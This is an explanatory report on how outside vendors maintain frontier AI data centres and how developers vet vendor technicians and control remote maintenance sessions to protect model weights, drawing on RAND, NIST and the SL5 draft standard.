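# Third-party vendor access for maintaining frontier AI infrastructure, and the controls on it

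## What outside vendors maintain, and why they need access

Frontier AI infrastructure consists of the buildings, machines and software that developers use to train their most capable models and run them for users. Developers seldom maintain all of it with their own staff. Chip makers, server makers, cloud companies, software suppliers and cooling contractors install parts of it, repair them and send updates. "Vendor" here means any of these companies, including its technicians and software. Maintenance access is a vendor's permission to reach a system, physically or over a network, to diagnose, repair, update or replace part of it. Unlike evaluators and customers, who send inputs to a finished model and read its outputs, maintenance workers reach the systems that run the model, where refusals and filters trained into it offer no protection.

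Most of the worry about this access concerns model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up about half a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Reflection AI gives Beam's weights away, but a model with secret weights of the same size would be just as portable. Training creates more copies of the weights, because the system regularly saves the model's state in checkpoints so that a run can restart after a failure.

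### From the building up to the model

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing environment of an AI data centre into four zones. The computing zone contains the machines that train and run models, and the data storage zone contains training data and saved models. Users and administrators enter through the access zone, and administrators configure and monitor the whole system from the management zone. The draft leaves power, cooling and the building to separate work, though vendors work on these too.

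Electrical contractors usually maintain the transformers, batteries and generators, and cooling contractors maintain the chillers, pumps and pipes, including the pipes that carry liquid to the chips in dense racks. They do most of this work on site. The makers of the control equipment may also keep a remote connection for reading sensors and changing settings. A worker with access to the power or cooling systems can stop the machines, and Guo and Tomlinson count attacks on power and cooling controls among the ways to deny service. A pump controller ordinarily has no path to the data, but a contractor repairing a coolant pipe may be standing next to an open server.

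The servers in the computing zone hold accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, most often graphics processing units (GPUs). *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's machines as having more than 100 replaceable units each. When monitoring detects a fault, Google takes the machine offline and tests it for many hours. Diagnostic software then identifies a suspect part, a technician reseats or replaces it, and the tests begin again. If the machine still fails after a set number of rounds, expert technicians take over.

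Whether the operator or the vendor makes a repair depends on the part. At IBM's Vela cluster, according to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024), the operations team replaced failed memory modules itself. The vendor handled most failures of the board that holds the GPUs and of the links between GPUs. A technician who has the case open for such a repair could remove a local drive or plug in a device. Data may also remain in an accelerator. Guo and Tomlinson warn that badly cleared memory can expose remnants of one job to the next tenant.

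Much other work on a server can be done remotely. Each server has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate processor that lets administrators control the server even when its main system is off. They can use it to restart the machine, change how it boots and install firmware, which is software that is stored in a hardware component and runs beneath the operating system. The component's maker normally writes the firmware, and the operator installs it. Anyone with a BMC login therefore has considerable control over the server, and a malicious change to firmware can survive completely reinstalling the operating system (as the later section on updates explains).

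An operator can depend on a supplier for a long time to fix a single fault. *From ASIC to Fleet* (Gupta, Duyck and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in a supplier's network-card firmware at Meta, on general-purpose servers that shared one card among several hosts. An error on one host made the card send pause signals endlessly, which cut off the other hosts and their BMC. More than 1,500 racks showed the fault. Meta's staff could change a switch setting and cycle the power, but the supplier took 52 weeks to deliver a fix. Maintenance may also have to be done on site when the remote connection fails. In a separate incident, a failed card left the BMC unreachable, and somebody had to pull the tray of servers out of the rack.

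To maintain a network, technicians on site swap cables, network cards and optical transceivers, the parts that convert electrical signals to light. The switch maker's engineers may help remotely with settings and firmware. Administrative control of a switch gives much more access than replacing a cable, because someone who has it may be able to copy the traffic that crosses the switch. In training, that traffic includes updates to the model.

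Storage vendors may work closer to the model weights than any other vendor. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a South Korean cluster of 504 GPUs on which the developer Upstage trained a 102-billion-parameter model. For most of the run, the system saved a checkpoint about every two and a quarter hours, and each server wrote about 20 gigabytes each time. Storage use rose by about 510 terabytes in 55 days, mainly because checkpoints accumulated. Storage vendors' engineers replace drives on site and often diagnose slow performance remotely. Unless encryption prevents it, an engineer with full administrative rights could read every checkpoint.

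The management zone contains most of the management plane. These are the networks and software that administrators use to control machines, and they are separate from the work the machines do. They include scheduling software, which assigns jobs to servers. Its supplier usually supports it remotely, by sending updates or working with the operator's engineers on difficult faults. A scheduler can start programs on any server it manages, so its administrator may be able to access any data those programs can read.

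Serving software loads the weights into accelerators and produces answers for users. A gateway in the access zone receives and routes requests, and operators often log both the requests and the responses there. Suppliers of these programs also work mostly remotely, and many never log in but ship code that the operator runs. That code handles the weights, the users' conversations or both.

### Who owns the machines

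At its own site, a developer decides which vendors come in and can have employees accompany them. It can also use fewer vendors. After years of trouble with suppliers' network cards, Meta designed its own and took over the firmware, testing and repair. Gupta and colleagues report a twelvefold fall in unplanned unavailability over ten months and 37% less time per repair, compared with vendor cards on the same platform. This is Meta's account of its own product, and it covers general-purpose servers rather than accelerator machines. The work also required an in-house chip team, so most developers will still need suppliers.

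In a rented cloud, the cloud company is itself the vendor, because it owns the servers, employs or hires the technicians, and holds the BMC logins. *SIGMA* (2025) describes how repairs worked on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. When the team running the training platform found a faulty machine, it filed a support ticket. An Azure team then checked the fault, took the physical machine out of service and repaired it, which could take several days. The two teams later automated the hand-off, so the platform now opens the ticket itself, attaches diagnostic data, and tests the replacement before giving it work. Both before and after this change, the tenant decides when to stop using a machine and when to trust it again, but not which technicians work on the hardware.

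The host may also rely on other companies. IBM Cloud ran Vela for IBM's researchers, but the GPU boards went back to their supplier. A tenant may have no contract with such a supplier and may not know its name. Guo and Tomlinson describe a problem of trust among users, model owners and data-centre operators on shared infrastructure. Repairs add the supplier as a fourth party.

In leased space, the developer owns the servers and another firm owns the building. The landlord typically provides power, cooling and guards, and its staff may do small jobs on request, such as reseating a cable or pressing a power button. These staff can touch the servers but have no logins. The server maker's technicians have to enter the landlord's building to work on the developer's equipment, so the developer and the landlord must agree on who checks the technicians' identities and who escorts them to the rack.

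Real clusters mix these arrangements. Five companies jointly ran the Korean cluster: SK Telecom handled cloud operations, Upstage the model, Lablup the scheduling software, NVIDIA the hardware and VAST Data the storage. When the training job grew to 60 servers, loading its data took more than eight hours, although tests on two to four servers had shown no serious problem. No company could explain the delay from its own measurements. When they combined their measurements on a common timeline, they found that the application was sending the storage system many small, scattered reads instead of the large, continuous ones its designers had expected. Changes on both sides cut the loading time to under eight minutes. This example strongly supports letting vendors work together on a live system, but gives less support for letting them read the stored data, since they found the cause from measurements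 of traffic and load.

### How often something breaks

A large training job links thousands of accelerators so tightly that one failure can stop them all. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, and hardware caused 78% of them, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptions by component for a more recent Meta job. These add up to 678, and the paper also attributes 78% to hardware. The table compares both jobs with the Korean cluster. The daily rates are calculated from the published counts and, for the newer Meta job, assume eight GPUs per server.

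| Cluster | Period | Reported failures | Failures per 1,000 GPUs a day | Most frequent hardware causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3: up to 16,384 GPUs | 54 days | 419 interruptions | 0.47 | GPU faults 30.1%, GPU memory 17.2% |
| Meta, newer job: about 32,000 GPUs | About 74 days, inferred from the count and the rate | 678 interruptions | 0.29 | GPU memory 22.9%, devices on the server's internal PCIe connections 18.0% |
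| South Korea, 2025: 504 GPUs | 55 days | 17 failures | 0.61 | Links between GPUs 29.4%, GPU memory and GPU dropout 11.8% each |

The Korean rate is based on only 17 events, so it deserves little weight. The two Meta figures suggest that reliability improved. Salpekar and colleagues attribute a fall in one type of GPU fault to earlier engineering work and the quick removal of faulty GPUs, but other faults took its place. Some of the failing solid-state drives had a firmware bug that locked them into read-only mode, so fixing what looks like worn-out hardware may require the supplier's programmers. System cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions.

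Bigger clusters fail more often because they have more parts. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each network link lasts five years on average, link failures alone should cause the first job failure on a 100,000-GPU cluster in under half an hour. (Five years is about 43,800 hours, and dividing by 100,000 links gives 26 minutes.) Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between failures from all causes at 18 minutes, or 80 failures a day. But their own rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day implies only about 29 a day on the same number of GPUs. Newer hardware or the longer links between buildings might explain some of the gap, but Salpekar and colleagues do not reconcile the two numbers, and the lower one is the safer basis for planning repairs.

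Not every interruption requires a visit. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the processes could resolve 73%. These shares differ too much to assume that either applies to another cluster. Operators also try simpler fixes first. In the repair process that *AIReSim* (2026) simulates, most servers go through automated repair and reach a human only if that fails.

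The rate at which whole servers crash is a better basis for counting repairs. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* reports that about 2% of Vela's servers crashed in an average month and 5% in the worst. At those rates, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with eight GPUs in each of its 12,500 servers, would have about 250 crashes in an average month. That is about eight repairs a day, rising to about 21 a day in a month as bad as IBM's worst. The estimate assumes that current machines crash as often as IBM's older ones did and that each crash leads to one repair. It leaves out servers that slow down without crashing, which also need attention. On one 768-GPU job at IBM, a power supply fault in a single server made every step take almost three times as long.

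Vendors come for other reasons too. New clusters go through a trial period, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) calls the hardware vendors indispensable during its team's trial, which found faults as basic as badly seated cables. Healthy machines also get firmware updates. Meta's standard maintenance system takes servers out of production in batches, and needs about 60 days at best to install a network-card update on 90% of the fleet.

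Because vendor work arrives daily, an operator will be tempted to give vendors standing access, which stays valid between tasks, instead of approving each task separately. But when a server breaks, an extra hour spent checking a technician's identity or clearing a drive ties up spare capacity and delays training only if the spares run out. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that a fully synchronised training job on 100,000 GPUs would spend only 44% of its time training if it stalled for ten minutes after a failure every 18 minutes. Each stall ends when the job restarts on other machines, though, so the broken server can be repaired later. IBM kept about 10% of its servers in reserve for this purpose. Speed matters much more when the fault is in something the whole cluster shares, such as the storage system or a central switch.

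### Theft, tampering and loss of service

A vendor's access can lead to the theft of weights through several of the layers described above. A storage administrator could copy a checkpoint, or a technician could leave with a drive. Diagnosing a fault also sometimes requires inspecting the model. In one case, Meta's own engineers were looking for a server that silently produced wrong results. They found 32 consecutive parameters, out of two trillion, that had jumped to absurd values, and traced them back to the machine. A developer that asked a supplier to help with a similar fault would have to decide how much of the model the supplier could see.

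Tampering means altering firmware, software or the model itself so that it behaves differently or lets an attacker return. Such changes might be hard to find. In the same Meta job, accidental numerical faults caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers in investigations that took from several hours to several days. Someone who corrupted a machine on purpose would presumably avoid causing such obvious errors.

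Service can be lost without anyone intending harm. The firmware bug in Meta's network cards potentially affected more than 14,000 servers. A contractor who shuts the wrong valve, or a supplier who ships a faulty update, can do comparable damage while using legitimate access.

The protection a developer needs depends on the attackers it expects. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, set out a widely used scale of five security levels (SL1 to SL5), based on the attackers a developer can probably withstand: amateurs at SL1, professionals who go after easy opportunities at SL2, criminal syndicates and insiders at SL3, routine operations by leading state hacking organisations at SL4, and the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. Vendors matter most from SL3 upwards. A technician with a valid badge or login has much of an insider's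 access, and a state that cannot break into a developer directly may try to recruit the technician or break into the vendor. RAND built the scale around theft of weights, so a high level is little evidence that a developer could prevent a bad repair from stopping the cluster.

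## Vetting vendor companies and their technicians

A developer that gives a vendor access is trusting both the company and the technicians it sends. Vetting a well-run company can miss a thief it has unknowingly hired, and even an honest technician can work for a firm that has to obey a hostile government. The developer vets the company first because their contract is usually the only place to specify which checks the technicians must pass.

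*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a voluntary draft standard for AI developers, covers the vetting of both vendor companies and their technicians. It sets out what a developer would need to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that draws on security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. Version 0.1, from March 2026, takes selected controls from NIST's general security catalogue and adds instructions for AI.

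### The company

Vetting begins with an inventory of suppliers. The draft asks for a record of each direct supplier, what it provides, which system depends on it and how critical that system is. For maintenance, the developer also needs to record whether each supplier can log in, open a server or only send code. Contract size is a poor guide to risk, since a small controls company may have a remote connection to the coolant pumps.

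The NIST text includes "foreign ownership, control or influence" in a supplier review. Shareholdings are relatively easy to check, but a foreign investor may also control a company through the right to appoint directors, or influence it through a large loan. Some governments can legally order companies to cooperate with their intelligence services. Checking the technicians would then achieve little, since they would be following their employer's instructions. The developer has to repeat the ownership check after a sale, because a takeover can change who controls the vendor even if the same technicians keep doing the repairs. Domestic ownership doesn't rule out foreign influence, since a foreign state can still bribe somebody at a domestic firm.

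The review then covers the vendor's own security. Reviewers can use the vendor's documents, public information and intelligence reports, or the developer can hire an independent assessor. The most relevant questions are about how the vendor protects its access to customers' systems, including where it keeps their passwords, whether its engineers share accounts, and how soon a login stops working after someone resigns. A support desk that serves several AI developers is an attractive target because one break-in might give an attacker access to all of them. An audit certificate describes the vendor as it was on the day of the audit, and Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous assessment instead, with the same baseline criteria for every supplier.

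Where a vendor's staff work is a separate question from where it has its head office. A vendor that offers support around the clock may pass a fault from an engineer in one country to an engineer in another at the end of the working day. A background check that is routine in one country may be illegal or impossible in the other. Thiergart and colleagues list equivalent screening for non-US citizens and foreign offices among their unsolved problems. Meanwhile, a developer can ask the vendor which countries its staff will connect from and refuse some of them, although this will make support slower at night.

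Company checks most easily fail with subcontractors. Suppose a server maker promises that nobody will touch the developer's machines without a criminal-record check. It hires a regional repair firm, which fills a gap in its rota with a freelancer. Unless each contract passes the requirement on to the next, the freelancer isn't bound by it. The contractual duty to pass it on is called flow-down. Under the draft standard, this duty applies to relevant subcontractors throughout the supply chain, and developers should also look into suppliers three tiers down.

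Flow-down gets weaker with each layer of subcontracting. The developer has no contract with the repair firm, so it can complain only to the server maker, and probably only after something has gone wrong. It has more control if its contract with the server maker lets it approve subcontractors by name, inspect their screening records and turn away anyone from a firm it has not approved. A developer that rents cloud capacity may be unable to get even these rights, because the cloud company chooses the suppliers.

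These company checks depend on the developer being able to drop a vendor that fails them. A developer can replace a cooling contractor that will not disclose its owners, but it can hardly replace the maker of its accelerators in the middle of a training run. The checks are therefore least effective for the suppliers a developer depends on most. Thiergart and colleagues recommend using several suppliers for critical parts where feasible, and other safeguards where the market offers too few. When a developer cannot easily replace a supplier, it has to rely more on limiting what the supplier's technicians can reach on each visit or login.

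### The technician

Every later check depends on confirming the technician's identity, because a clean record is worthless if it belongs to someone else. Someone has to examine the technician's identity document during vetting, and then confirm that the same person arrives on site or starts the remote session. The usual next steps are a criminal-record check and a call to previous employers, who can expose invented jobs and unexplained gaps.

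Governments already apply such checks to outside workers. The Cabinet Office's *Government baseline personnel security standard* (2024) covers temporary staff and contractors as well as British civil servants and the armed forces. According to an earlier edition, the UK Government's *HMG Baseline Personnel Security Standard* (2018), all recruits had to be checked for unspent convictions. These are convictions that the law still requires people to disclose, so the check left out older and lesser offences.

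The depth of a background check should depend on what the person can do. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security bases the level of screening on the duties and authority of the post, the sensitivity of what the person can reach, and the injury that a compromise could cause. For example, CanadaBuys' *ITSM Security Classification Guide* (2019), written for a Canadian government IT service management contract, requires a Secret clearance for any employee of a contractor or subcontractor whose job might let them view, alter, destroy or affect the availability of the system's data. Workers who see only test data need a lower status, Enhanced Reliability, but they need the Secret clearance if the test set contains any real data.

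The Canadian rule would work well for an AI data centre. It applies according to what a worker can access, regardless of which company pays them, so a subcontractor's freelancer gets no easier treatment. It covers people who can take data offline as well as those who can read it, which would include some storage and network workers who never open a file. Its rule on test data also has a counterpart in repairs, where a diagnostic file that happens to contain part of a checkpoint should count as weights.

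After passing vetting, the technician signs an access agreement that sets out what they may do, what they must keep secret and how the developer will monitor them. Once they have signed, they cannot credibly claim they didn't know the rules, and the developer has grounds to end their access if they break even a minor one, though the agreement will not stop a spy.

Removing a technician's access deserves as much care as granting it. When a job ends, the developer can cancel the badge and login itself. When a technician resigns or is fired, only the vendor knows, so the contract must require the vendor to report it, preferably on the same day. The developer can catch missed reports by regularly comparing its list of active badges and accounts with the vendor's current staff list. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND study that extends the five-level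 scale from weights to research know-how, places formal exit procedures at the second level and the screening of new hires at the third. That order is sensible for vendors too, since closing a former technician's account takes little effort and requires no judgement about anyone's character.

### The SL5 draft's personnel levels

Thiergart and colleagues sort every position into one of five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5) by its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. SenL-1 is ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights. The organisation reviews each position's level once a year and whenever its duties change significantly.

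| Level | Checks before access | What the person accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Private disclosure form | Standard confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Private disclosure form | Also reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus verified interviews with the person and with referees | Also giving notice of travel and working under two-person control |
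| SenL-5 | Form, plus verified interviews with the person and with referees | Also special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

The form is a private version of Standard Form 86 (SF-86), the long questionnaire for US security clearance applicants, and relies on sources that a company can lawfully consult. Rescreening happens every 18 months at SenL-1, shortening to every 13 months at SenL-5, and also when someone moves to a more sensitive role or monitoring produces a warning. The draft leaves the exact tier definitions, vetting procedures and pass/fail criteria to a separate document, *The Sensitivity Levels Framework*, from November 2025.

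These intervals are shorter than the US government's, but they make private vetting look stricter than it is. Cloudaware's *PS-3 Personnel Screening (L)(M)(H)*, which reproduces the government's rules for its cloud suppliers, lists reinvestigation in the fifth year for a top secret clearance, the tenth for secret and the fifteenth for confidential, with none for low-risk positions. Most US government positions now also come under continuous vetting, which the *PV Basics Fact Sheet* describes as a service that routinely looks for new information about the holder. A private recheck every 13 months, by contrast, repeats a search of less extensive records.

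The draft also assigns sensitivity levels to outside developers' staff. It uses NIST's definition of "developer", a company that builds a system or component, so the rule clearly covers a supplier's firmware programmers. The rule also covers people with access to critical components. That could include a technician who replaces accelerators, though the draft does not mention repair work. The lower levels would make little difference for on-site repairs, because vendors without SenL-5 would need an escort in the protected areas (the later section on supervision covers escorts).

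A later edition of the SL5 Task Force's standard moves towards government vetting. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (2026), part of what appears to be a working web copy, gives 4 June 2026 as the date of the update but keeps the version number 0.1. In the same copy, the task force's *PS-3 Personnel Screening* offers companies two routes. They could enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates people and decides who passes, or run the SenL scheme alone. The task force says the government route gives the strongest assurance and that vetting at the highest levels is still being actively researched. The revised control no longer mentions the private form or the interviews. The task force seems to have lost confidence in private vetting, though it keeps the intervals of 18 to 13 months for companies that choose it.

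### What a private check cannot find

A private investigator can search court records, call former employers and read what people post online, but has no access to intelligence services' files. If a technician leaves a foreign contact off the form, a government might already know about that contact from another investigation, while the developer's investigator would have to learn of it from a referee or by luck.

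The law restricts private checks too. Thiergart and colleagues single out monitoring in California and Illinois as an open problem. California regulates background reports and gives people rights over their personal data, while Illinois restricts the collection of biometrics such as fingerprints and face scans. Vetting vendor staff is harder still because the developer is not their employer. The vendor holds the personnel file, and privacy law may prevent it from passing on a complaint or a disciplinary record. A developer can partly avoid this problem by asking the vendor to certify that each person passed an agreed check, without disclosing the results. The developer then relies on the vendor to have done the checks honestly and carefully.

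High turnover undermines a scheme based on rescreening. A technician who leaves after a year never reaches even the 13-month recheck, so only the initial check and the removal of access at the end apply to them. Substitutes are a more frequent problem. If a storage system fails while the usual technician is ill, the vendor may offer someone who can arrive in two hours, which is too little time for a worthwhile background check. The draft allows provisional access during vetting if other controls make up for the missing checks, but this exception could easily become the normal way technicians get access.

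A better arrangement is for the vendor to submit a list of named technicians in advance, with enough spare people to cover holidays and illness. NIST's text on screening outside developers already describes such a list, which lets the customer confirm everyone on it meets the requirements. A very large cluster could keep the same group busy, given the estimate earlier of about eight server repairs a day. Each technician would rarely visit a small site, so the vendor would have less reason to keep a vetted group for it. Anyone not on the list would work under escort.

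Screening technicians before they receive access cannot detect later attempts to recruit them. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces RAND's list of ways in which intelligence services recruit or use people, including bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. Screening helps most directly against placed candidates, though it may also reveal debts or secrets that make someone easier to bribe or blackmail.

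### How well screening predicts harm

The evidence from AI security is weak because it consists of expert opinion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, with ten participants attending in person and ten contributing separately, and interviewed eight experts. The participants rated how feasible attacks were and how well security measures would work against them. They consistently put human intelligence first among the threats, ahead of technical attacks. Only three had expertise in human-intelligence attacks, and one in supply-chain attacks. The study also concerned research know-how, which employees carry in their heads, rather than repairs by outsiders.

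According to the study, planted employees remain hard to detect even at the fourth level, and the cleared personnel required at the fifth level are a more direct but still imperfect defence. The study did not compare how often screened and unscreened workers later caused harm, so it gives no success rate for screening.

It would be difficult to study whether background checks predict misconduct by technicians. People who fail a check do not get the job, so nobody finds out what they would have done in it. Serious cases are rare, and insiders who were never caught appear in the data as honest workers.

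Even a good check is also limited by how few technicians are dangerous. For illustration, suppose that 10 out of 10,000 technicians would steal or sabotage, and that a check flags 8 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest, or about 500 people. Fewer than 2% of those flagged are dangerous, and two dangerous people still get in. A developer might accept this for the few jobs that give access to weights, where one theft could be disastrous. Applying the check to everyone who replaces cables would not be worthwhile, and would be unfair to the roughly 500 people wrongly flagged.

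Behaviour at work may be a more useful signal than a person's past. The NIST text in the SL5 draft refers to "compelling evidence" that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some types of insider crime. It gives no figures there, and many people quarrel at work without committing crimes. If the claim is right, the technician's managers and colleagues at the vendor are best placed to notice a warning. A developer that sees the technician for two hours a month will probably miss it. This is a reason to require vendors to report serious concerns about anyone on the approved list, and to suspend that person's access while someone investigates.

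### Whether governments should do the vetting

The argument for government clearances is that only a government can search intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting may be inadequate against the states that SL5 is supposed to stop. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report on model weights, proposes that two US agencies, one for cybersecurity and one for counterintelligence, design a screening process for AI staff with sensitive access. He accepts that this might need exceptions to employment law, and cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent (described in the later section on electricity and nuclear power). He also wants faster clearances for key people in the industry, so that the government can share classified warnings with them.

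According to a RAND guide, US government vetting determines whether someone can hold a security clearance, whether they are fit for a job, and whether they can hold a position of public trust. A developer might get much of the benefit of a full clearance from a more limited service, in which the government checks a technician's name against its records and answers yes or no. The SL5 Task Force says information-sharing of this general kind would greatly help the private scheme.

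Some vendors may not be eligible for government security screening. The Government of Canada's *Personnel security screening overview* describes screening for organisations that need access to sensitive government information or secure sites, or that bid for or work on government contracts, subcontracts or leases with security requirements. A cooling contractor at a private AI data centre may meet none of these conditions. For the United States, Thiergart and colleagues suggest classified contracts or new legislation as solutions, but either would take time to arrange.

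Delay is the most familiar complaint about security clearances. ClearanceJobs' *State of the Security Clearance Process* (2025) describes a backlog of more than 500,000 investigations at the US Defense Department that led to a reform law in 2004. That figure is too old to show how long a technician would wait today, but people who already have a clearance still face problems. *Improving Security Clearance Mobility*, from INSA, a US association of intelligence contractors and agencies, describes duplicated checks and delays when cleared contractor staff move between posts, years after INSA published 14 recommendations on the subject. A technician who serves several customers could face the same duplication. Agencies can let people start work on a preliminary decision, but a technician would then be working on the machines before the full investigation is complete.

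Nationality rules would shrink the pool of workers. Under a US Department of Defense directive on clearances in industry, immigrants can hold only a limited access authorisation, not the clearance available to citizens. RAND's fifth level goes further, restricting the most sensitive know-how to people cleared by a single country and ruling out routine sharing with foreign staff. Applying that restriction to maintenance would stop vendors from passing a fault between engineers around the world, and could exclude the only specialist who understands a particular switch or storage system.

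An essay on Open Casebook criticizes clearances for certifying people at fixed points in time, giving little weight to the individual's interests, and offering few chances to appeal. It also says the growing use of private contractors is straining the system. Continuous vetting partly addresses the timing problem. Fairness would matter more if ordinary repair work required a clearance, because a mistaken refusal could shut a technician out of much of the available work.

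The case for clearances is therefore strongest for a small, stable group, such as storage administrators who could read checkpoints, vendor engineers stationed permanently at the site, and the people who sign firmware. They stay long enough to justify the wait for a clearance, and a planted agent among them could do the most damage. For the much larger number of people who swap parts and repair pumps, a basic check and an escort make more sense. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* does not settle whether private vetting can ever be enough at SL5.

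## Opening, limiting and closing a remote maintenance session

An operator can vet a vendor's engineers thoroughly and still give them far more access than a repair needs. The main alternative to standing access for remote work is just-in-time access, in which the operator opens access for one approved job, restricts it to the equipment involved and withdraws it afterwards.

NIST's general security catalogue, SP 800-53, covers remote maintenance in control MA-4, Nonlocal Maintenance. As reproduced in STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, MA-4 requires the operator to approve and monitor the work, allow only the remote tools documented in its security plan, use strong authentication, keep records, and end the session and its network connections when the work is done. MA-4 is in all three of NIST's baselines, the standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. It also covers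 work done over an internal network, so it can apply to an engineer in the developer's own office.

NIST has also adapted the catalogue to supercomputers, which AI clusters closely resemble. The public draft of *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) starts from the moderate baseline and tailors 60 of its controls. It leaves MA-4 unchanged, but several of its changes to other controls affect remote repairs. The final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) also tailors 60 controls.

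### From the fault to the login

In a hypothetical case, a storage controller in a training cluster keeps restarting, which slows every job, and the operator's staff cannot find the cause. They open a ticket that identifies the controller and describes the fault and the work they want the storage vendor to do. The person approving the session compares the vendor's request with the ticket, and a later reviewer uses it to tell which commands belonged to the repair. If the vendor reports the fault first, the operator should call back on a known number, because an attacker could pose as the vendor and invent a fault to get a login.

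The system's owner then decides whether to allow the session. An optional addition to the control, MA-4(5), requires approval for each session and advance notice to named people, but CSF Tools' *MA-4* does not include it in any baseline. An operator could therefore argue that a single general approval of a vendor's remote work satisfies even the high baseline, but a general approval is too weak for systems that hold model weights.

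The approver also has to read and understand the request, or approval only delays the work. According to myctrl.tools' *MA-4(5) Approvals And Notifications*, approvers need to know enough about security and the system to judge whether the proposed work is appropriate. In the storage case, a competent approver would ask whether the vendor could diagnose the fault from exported error logs without logging in, and whether the controller holds checkpoints.

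Next, the engineer proves who they are. The guidance on myctrl.tools defines strong authentication as multi-factor and resistant to replay, so someone who records a login cannot reuse it. One example is a certificate on a physical token that the engineer unlocks with a passphrase or fingerprint. A password alone would let in anyone who tricks the engineer into revealing it. If several engineers share an account, the operator cannot check the person connecting against its list of vetted technicians.

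The operator then issues a credential that works only for this engineer, on this controller, from two o'clock until five. If it never expired, anyone with the engineer's laptop might be able to use it to reach the cluster months later. Short-lived credentials also limit the damage when a vendor forgets to report that an engineer has resigned, since the former engineer would need a new approval to get back in.

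### The broker and its restrictions

The engineer connects to an access broker, a system that every remote vendor session must pass through. The broker checks the credential and the approval, opens its own connection to the controller and relays the engineer's commands. It can hold the controller's administrator password so that the engineer never sees it. Without a broker, each vendor would use its own remote-support software, and the operator would have to secure and monitor dozens of separate entry points.

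Guo and colleagues call for an approved route of this kind into the management zone, such as a gateway or a bastion host (a hardened machine that controls entry), on a different network path from the one ordinary users take. The broker also has to cover the BMCs. Guo and Tomlinson note that these connect to the management zone over a separate network, and that attackers can use known weaknesses to move from a BMC to the server it controls. A vendor with direct access to the BMC network could bypass a broker that covers only ordinary logins.

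Anyone who takes over a broker can reach every system behind it, so it needs prompt patches and very few administrators. The broker's supplier should not repair it through a session the broker itself controls, because a faulty or compromised broker could not reliably restrict the supplier's access.

During the session, the engineer should be able to run only the commands the job requires. Without this limit, the storage engineer could copy any unencrypted checkpoints. Diagnosing the storage controller might involve reading error counters and restarting a process, but not copying files, creating accounts or installing firmware. A list of permitted commands is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a scripting tool left off the forbidden list could do the work of many commands on it. The engineer will sometimes need a command that nobody foresaw and will have to ask the approver to add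 it.

The broker should restrict destinations as well. The supercomputing draft warns that rights in one zone may not automatically carry over to another, but it also allows users who have logged in to move between machines without repeating multi-factor authentication, as long as they keep the same identity. This suits a researcher whose job runs on thousands of servers, but it could let a vendor repairing one faulty controller reach the rest of the cluster.

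The operator can use the cluster's existing scheduler to confine a vendor's engineer to a faulty compute server. Under the draft, users can log in only to servers the scheduler has assigned to them, so the operator could assign the vendor only the faulty one. The draft also lets administrators run maintenance as a scheduled job with full privileges. For a routine procedure, the operator could check the vendor's script, run it as such a job and send back the results, so the vendor wouldn't need to log in.

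A cap on the rate of outgoing data limits how much a dishonest engineer can take. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security AI data centres limit how fast data passes through their gateways. Copying the half-terabyte model from the first section in three hours would take a connection of about 370 megabits per second, while typed commands and text output need very little bandwidth. At one megabit per second, an engineer could remove at most 1.35 gigabytes in a three-hour session, less than 0.3% of the model. But 400 such sessions could transfer 540 gigabytes, more than the whole model, so the operator has to track the total across sessions as well as cap each one.

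### Ending the session

The broker should end the session at five o'clock even if the engineer forgets to log out. On supercomputers, however, Guo and colleagues say that sessions with running jobs should not end automatically in the computing zone, and that operators often set the time before users must log in again to infinity. Those exceptions protect long calculations, but the draft keeps normal re-authentication in the management zone, where much remote vendor work takes place.

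A hard cut-off can do damage too, for instance by interrupting a firmware installation. The broker can warn the engineer beforehand, and the approver can extend the session after checking why the job is late. The operator also needs a way to cut off a suspicious session immediately, which US power-grid rules already require for vendor connections (covered in the section on electricity). Someone has to monitor the session to know when to use it, which the next section covers.

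Programs started by a vendor's engineer can keep running after the remote session closes. The draft recommends tools such as GNU Screen and tmux, which keep a process running after its user disconnects. A researcher can use them to protect a long debugging run, but a vendor's forgotten diagnostic script or a program secretly copying files would also keep running. The operator should therefore stop leftover processes, remove temporary accounts, login keys, scheduled tasks and remote-support software, and change any password the engineer saw.

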